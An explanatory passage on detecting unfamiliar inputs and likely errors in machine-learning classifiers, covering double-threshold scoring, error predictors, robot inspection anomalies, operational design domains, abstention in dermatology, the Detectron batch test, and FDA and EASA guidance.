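The researchers' measure, DS-F1 (for "double scoring"), is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves. Suppose a test has 100 familiar X-rays, 90 of which the program reads correctly, and 20 X-rays that show diseases outside its list. If all 120 outputs pass, F1 is 180/220, or 0.82. If a pair of thresholds lets 85 outputs pass and 80 of them are correct, F1 rises to 160/185, or 0.86.

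DS-F1 counts an error whenever a system lets an unfamiliar input through. That is appropriate for new classes, but it would also penalise a system for letting through a child's X-ray that the program had read correctly.

The table gives results for two networks. ReAct, as before, clips unusually high values inside the network.

| Network and familiar data | Scores | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
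| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | MSP alone | 0.674 | 0.570 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | GRAM alone | 0.532 | 0.461 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | MSP and GRAM | 0.674 | 0.592 |
| DINOv3, ImageNet | MSP alone | 0.754 | 0.844 |
| DINOv3, ImageNet | MSP and ReAct | 0.768 | 0.853 |

On CIFAR-100, GRAM had the lowest F1 of any single score, but it was the best score to combine with MSP on far-OOD images. GRAM may measure almost nothing but novelty, which would add what MSP lacks. On near-OOD images, no score combined with MSP raised the CIFAR-100 value above 0.677. With DINOv3, however, adding a second score helped slightly more on near-OOD images than on far-OOD ones.

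A second score can never lower DS-F1, because a developer can set its threshold to let everything pass. But finding the best thresholds requires knowing the right answers. In a more realistic test, the researchers chose thresholds using CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data and then tested them on handwritten digits. F1 was 0.244 with MSP alone, 0.249 with ReAct alone and 0.260 with both. With the best thresholds for the digits, the pair would have reached 0.319 and MSP alone 0.272. Using the wrong thresholds therefore lowered the pair's F1 by more than the second score raised it.

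Better training also helped more than a second score. The researchers' training method, SURE+, combines stronger alterations of the training images with changes to how the network learns. It raised the CIFAR-100 classifier's accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%. It also raised DS-F1 with MSP alone to 0.707 on near-OOD images and 0.614 on far-OOD images.

### Learning from past errors

A developer can also train a second model to predict the first one's errors, using past inputs with known answers, such as X-rays for which later tests settled the diagnosis. The second model might learn that the first often misses small tumours behind the heart, which a novelty score wouldn't reveal.

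The predictor is a classifier with "right" and "wrong" as its labels, so it has the same weakness as a cat-dog classifier shown an airplane. If the hospital's records cover only adults, they contain no case in which the program mistook a toddler's thymus for an enlarged heart. The predictor may have learned that reports of an obviously enlarged heart are usually right, and so give the toddler's X-ray a low chance of error. The hospital would also need new records after each update to the program, because the new version may make different errors.

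In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) combine detection of known failures with novelty detection. Their robot points a camera at gauges in offices and industrial sites. They trained one network on 14 videos of successful inspections and another on 14 videos of known failures, such as a partly hidden gauge. Each network predicts the next frame of a video, and a large prediction error means the video is unlike the ones that network was trained on.

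The system classifies the inspection as a success if only the success network predicts the video well, as a known failure if only the failure network does, and as an anomaly if neither does. The robot waits for the next command after a success and records a known failure so that it can revisit the gauge later. When an anomaly comes from a distant, blurry view, the robot zooms in and tries again.

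The researchers set each network's threshold using either separate successful videos or separate failed ones. The table shows the share of test videos classified correctly with each choice, for the score they considered most reliable.

| Share of videos each threshold was meant to pass | Anomalies | Known failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | 92% | 91% |
| 95% | 77% | 89% | 76% |
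| 100% | 0% | 0% | 9% |

With the loosest thresholds, both networks accept nearly every video, and the rule then gives no classification. The good results at 90% may be optimistic, because the researchers picked that setting after comparing results on the same 135 test videos. The anomalies, such as glare and blur, were also things people had thought of, even though the networks hadn't trained on them.

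In this task, anomalies such as glare are less dangerous than known failures such as a poor viewing angle. Glare prevents the robot from reading the gauge at all, while a poor angle can produce a wrong reading that nobody questions. A system that warned only about novel conditions would miss those wrong readings.

### Stated limits of use

Software can detect some differences from the training data without a learned detector. If a developer states that a program is for patients aged 14 and over, software can compare that limit with the patient's age. It can check the scanner model and body part in the same way, if the image file records them correctly.

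The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) formalizes this idea in its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. The agency asks developers to define an operational domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as weather and location, and then refine it into an operational design domain for the machine-learning component. The limits can depend on each other, so the domain for a camera system might include light rain by day but not at night.

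In the earlier hospital example, an age check would flag all 500 children's X-rays and none of the adults', so it would match the perfect novelty detector with almost no computation. Like that detector, it would miss most of the errors, which are on adults' X-rays.

A developer who has measured accuracy by age can choose a more useful limit. The commercial X-ray software described at the start was wrong for 10% of the children aged 7 to 14 and 22% of those aged 2 to 6. A warning for children under 7 would be about twice as likely to point to an error as one for the older group.

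A failed check also gives the reason for the warning, such as "patient aged 4; tested only on patients aged 14 and over". The messages that improved predictions in *Warnings and Endorsements* came from checks like this.

The drawback is that someone has to think of each limit in advance. An adult with a disease outside the program's list would pass every check on age, scanner and body part. Choosing the limits is hard even in aviation, where engineers routinely define operating conditions. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises EASA's framework for giving limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about a whole system into a defined domain for its neural network.

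Developers can add simple checks on the image itself. *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a study of skin-image classifiers, recommends checking focus and lighting first and asking the user to retake a bad photo. Software can measure blur without any information about the classifier's training data.

### Withholding the output

A system can also withhold its output and pass the case to a person. Skin diseases are a good test of this because there are far more of them than a classifier can learn. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) used photos from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. The 26 most common conditions made up about 80% of cases. The other 199 were too rare for the classifier to learn individually, and some had only one example.

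The researchers divided the rare conditions into three groups, for training, tuning and testing. No condition appeared in more than one group, so the test measured whether the classifier could recognise a previously unseen disease as outside its list. This is near-OOD detection, since every image shows a skin problem.

Guha Roy and colleagues gave each rare condition in the training group its own class, called an abstention class, whereas earlier methods often put all the outliers into one extra class. Training penalised the network for choosing the wrong condition and for confusing common conditions with rare ones. Adding up the probabilities of the abstention classes gives the chance that the condition is rare. In an invented example, the network gives eczema a probability of 0.30, psoriasis 0.10, and four rare conditions 0.15 each. Eczema is the most likely single diagnosis, but the chance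 of a rare condition is 0.60, so the system would defer to a clinician.

The researchers report that this method worked better than existing methods that also train on outliers. It needs labeled examples of rare conditions, which many medical datasets contain but most developers in other fields lack. The test may understate how well the method would work in a clinic, where some rare conditions would have been in its training data.

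Giving a model the option to abstain doesn't guarantee that it will abstain on the right cases. In the stress-test study, a skin classifier trained with a loss that let it decline to answer was no better than one with standard training at separating reliable predictions from unreliable ones. Another model in the study distinguished melanoma from benign lesions. It was about as confident on two kinds of lesion missing from its training data as it was on melanomas, so withholding its low-confidence outputs would not have protected patients with those lesions.

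Whether withholding is better than warning depends on how accurate the user is without the model. In the hospital example, the weaker detector flagged 625 outputs, of which about 517 (83%) were right. If the hospital withheld all of them, doctors alone would have to be right more than 83% of the time to do better than the program. If they were right 90% of the time, they would get about 563 right. If they were right 75% of the time, they would get about 469 right and would do better to accept the program's outputs.

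### Testing a batch

One fifteen-year-old's X-ray can look just like an adult's, but fifty X-rays of fifteen-year-olds will probably show signs of growing bone far more often than fifty X-rays of adults. Testing a whole batch can therefore establish that it comes from a different source even when nobody could tell from any one image.

The simple model of normally distributed scores shows how much a batch helps. Suppose unfamiliar inputs score only half a standard deviation higher than familiar ones. A threshold that flags 5% of familiar inputs then flags 13% of unfamiliar ones. The average of $n$ independent scores varies less than a single score, by a factor of $\sqrt n$, so with the same false alarm rate the chance of flagging an unfamiliar batch is

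$$\Phi(0.5\sqrt n - 1.645).$$

This is 47% for 10 inputs, 72% for 20 and 97% for 50.

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) proposes a batch test called the Detectron, which depends on the classifier as well as the inputs. It trains new classifiers to give right answers on the original training data while disagreeing with the deployed classifier on the new batch. The training data largely settle the answers for a familiar batch, so a new classifier can't easily disagree without also getting familiar inputs wrong. Disagreeing is easier on an unfamiliar batch because the training data leave more of the answers open.

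For a deployed classifier $f$, a new classifier $g$ and $N$ classes, the loss for an input $x$ in the batch is

$$\tilde\ell(x) = -\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{c\neq f(x)}\log g_c(x),$$

where $g_c(x)$ is the probability that $g$ gives to class $c$. The loss is low when $g$ spreads its probability over the classes that $f$ did not choose. The full training loss adds this to the usual loss on the training data, with a weight of $1/(|Q|+1)$ for a batch of $|Q|$ inputs. In a batch of 20, the weight is 1/21, so disagreeing on every input is worth less than getting one more training example right.

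The Detectron trains up to five such classifiers, each on the inputs that the earlier ones have not disagreed about. It repeats the process on 100 batches of familiar inputs to see how much disagreement is normal, and raises an alarm if the new batch produces more disagreement than 95% of those batches. A variant measures the entropy of the classifiers' average prediction instead.

The table shows how often the entropy variant detected three kinds of shift, compared with the relative Mahalanobis distance, a novelty score.

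| Shift | Method | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | Detectron | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | Relative distance | 16% | 40% | 89% |
| Heart patients in other health systems | Detectron | 45% | 88% | 100% |
| Heart patients in other health systems | Relative distance | 11% | 36% | 66% |
| Newer photos of the CIFAR-10 classes | Detectron | 35% | 56% | 92% |
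| Newer photos of the CIFAR-10 classes | Relative distance | 5% | 3% | 4% |

A test that ignored its inputs would raise an alarm 5% of the time, so the relative distance did not detect the newer photos. All three shifts lowered the classifiers' accuracy, so the results show how often the Detectron detects a harmful shift, but not how often it raises an alarm for a harmless one.

These batches came entirely from the new source. If only 5% of a hospital's X-rays are of children, the average novelty score rises by a twentieth as much, and the hospital needs about 400 times as many X-rays for the same chance of detecting the change (20,000 instead of 50 in the simple model). Batch tests are therefore better suited to detecting a new scanner than an occasional unusual patient.

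An alarm about a batch should go to whoever runs the system, who can test the program on labeled cases or stop using it. At a 5% false alarm rate, a hospital that tested one batch a week would get two or three false alarms a year, which is far easier to tolerate than several needless warnings a day. The main drawback is the computation required, since each test involves training several classifiers.

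Ginsberg and colleagues also warn that such alarms could worsen inequality. If a model passes the Detectron's test at two hospitals but fails it at a third, patients at the third may receive worse care. The researchers recommend collecting more diverse training data instead of just withholding the model from those patients.

### What regulators ask for

Regulators have so far asked mainly for monitoring over time. In its 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that manufacturers monitor changes in a device's inputs that could affect its performance. It lists shifts in input data among the things a monitoring plan may cover, but notes that such changes don't always raise concerns about harm to patients.

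The recommendations are not binding. The FDA generally doesn't require a monitoring plan for devices that take the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer must show that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. But it may make a plan a condition of approval for devices that go through its stricter premarket approval process. The guidance was still a draft when the FDA compiled a list of planned guidance that was online in February 2026. The agency also asked for comments, by December 1, 2025, on how to measure the real-world performance of these devices (Yoo and Bailey, 2025, *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*).

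In its aviation guidance, EASA treats the operational design domain as the framework for monitoring data during operation, so input monitoring is part of the design. But the agency describes its objectives as a first, non-definitive set that anticipates future requirements. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that EASA opened a formal proposal on trustworthy AI to three months of consultation and planned a second for 2026.

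### When a novelty flag is still the best trigger

A plain novelty flag works best when many inputs belong to classes the model can't output. In the dermatology data, about 200 of every 1,000 cases show a rare condition, and a classifier limited to the 26 common ones gets all of these wrong. Suppose it also gets a quarter of the common cases wrong, and a detector flags 30% of the rare cases and 5% of the common ones. The detector then flags 60 rare cases and 40 common ones, and about 70 of the 100 flagged outputs are wrong. With the same detection rates, 17% of flagged outputs were wrong in the X-ray example, where unfamiliar inputs were scarcer and the program was right about most of them.

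The other triggers are of limited use for these patients. Age and scanner type don't reveal a rare disease, and a predictor trained on errors with common conditions has no examples of it. A confidence score may catch some cases, but the melanoma classifier was confident on unfamiliar lesions, which suggests that the score would miss others. If a developer has examples of rare conditions, abstention classes should work better than a plain flag.

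Novelty flags are also useful where nobody looks at the inputs and the developer has no record of failures. A robot at a new site may meet conditions that nobody has listed, and it can respond to a flag by taking another picture or asking for help. If a hospital's software sends a knee X-ray mislabeled as a chest X-ray to a chest program overnight, a check on the recorded body part would miss the error, but a novelty detector could stop the image before anyone reads the result.
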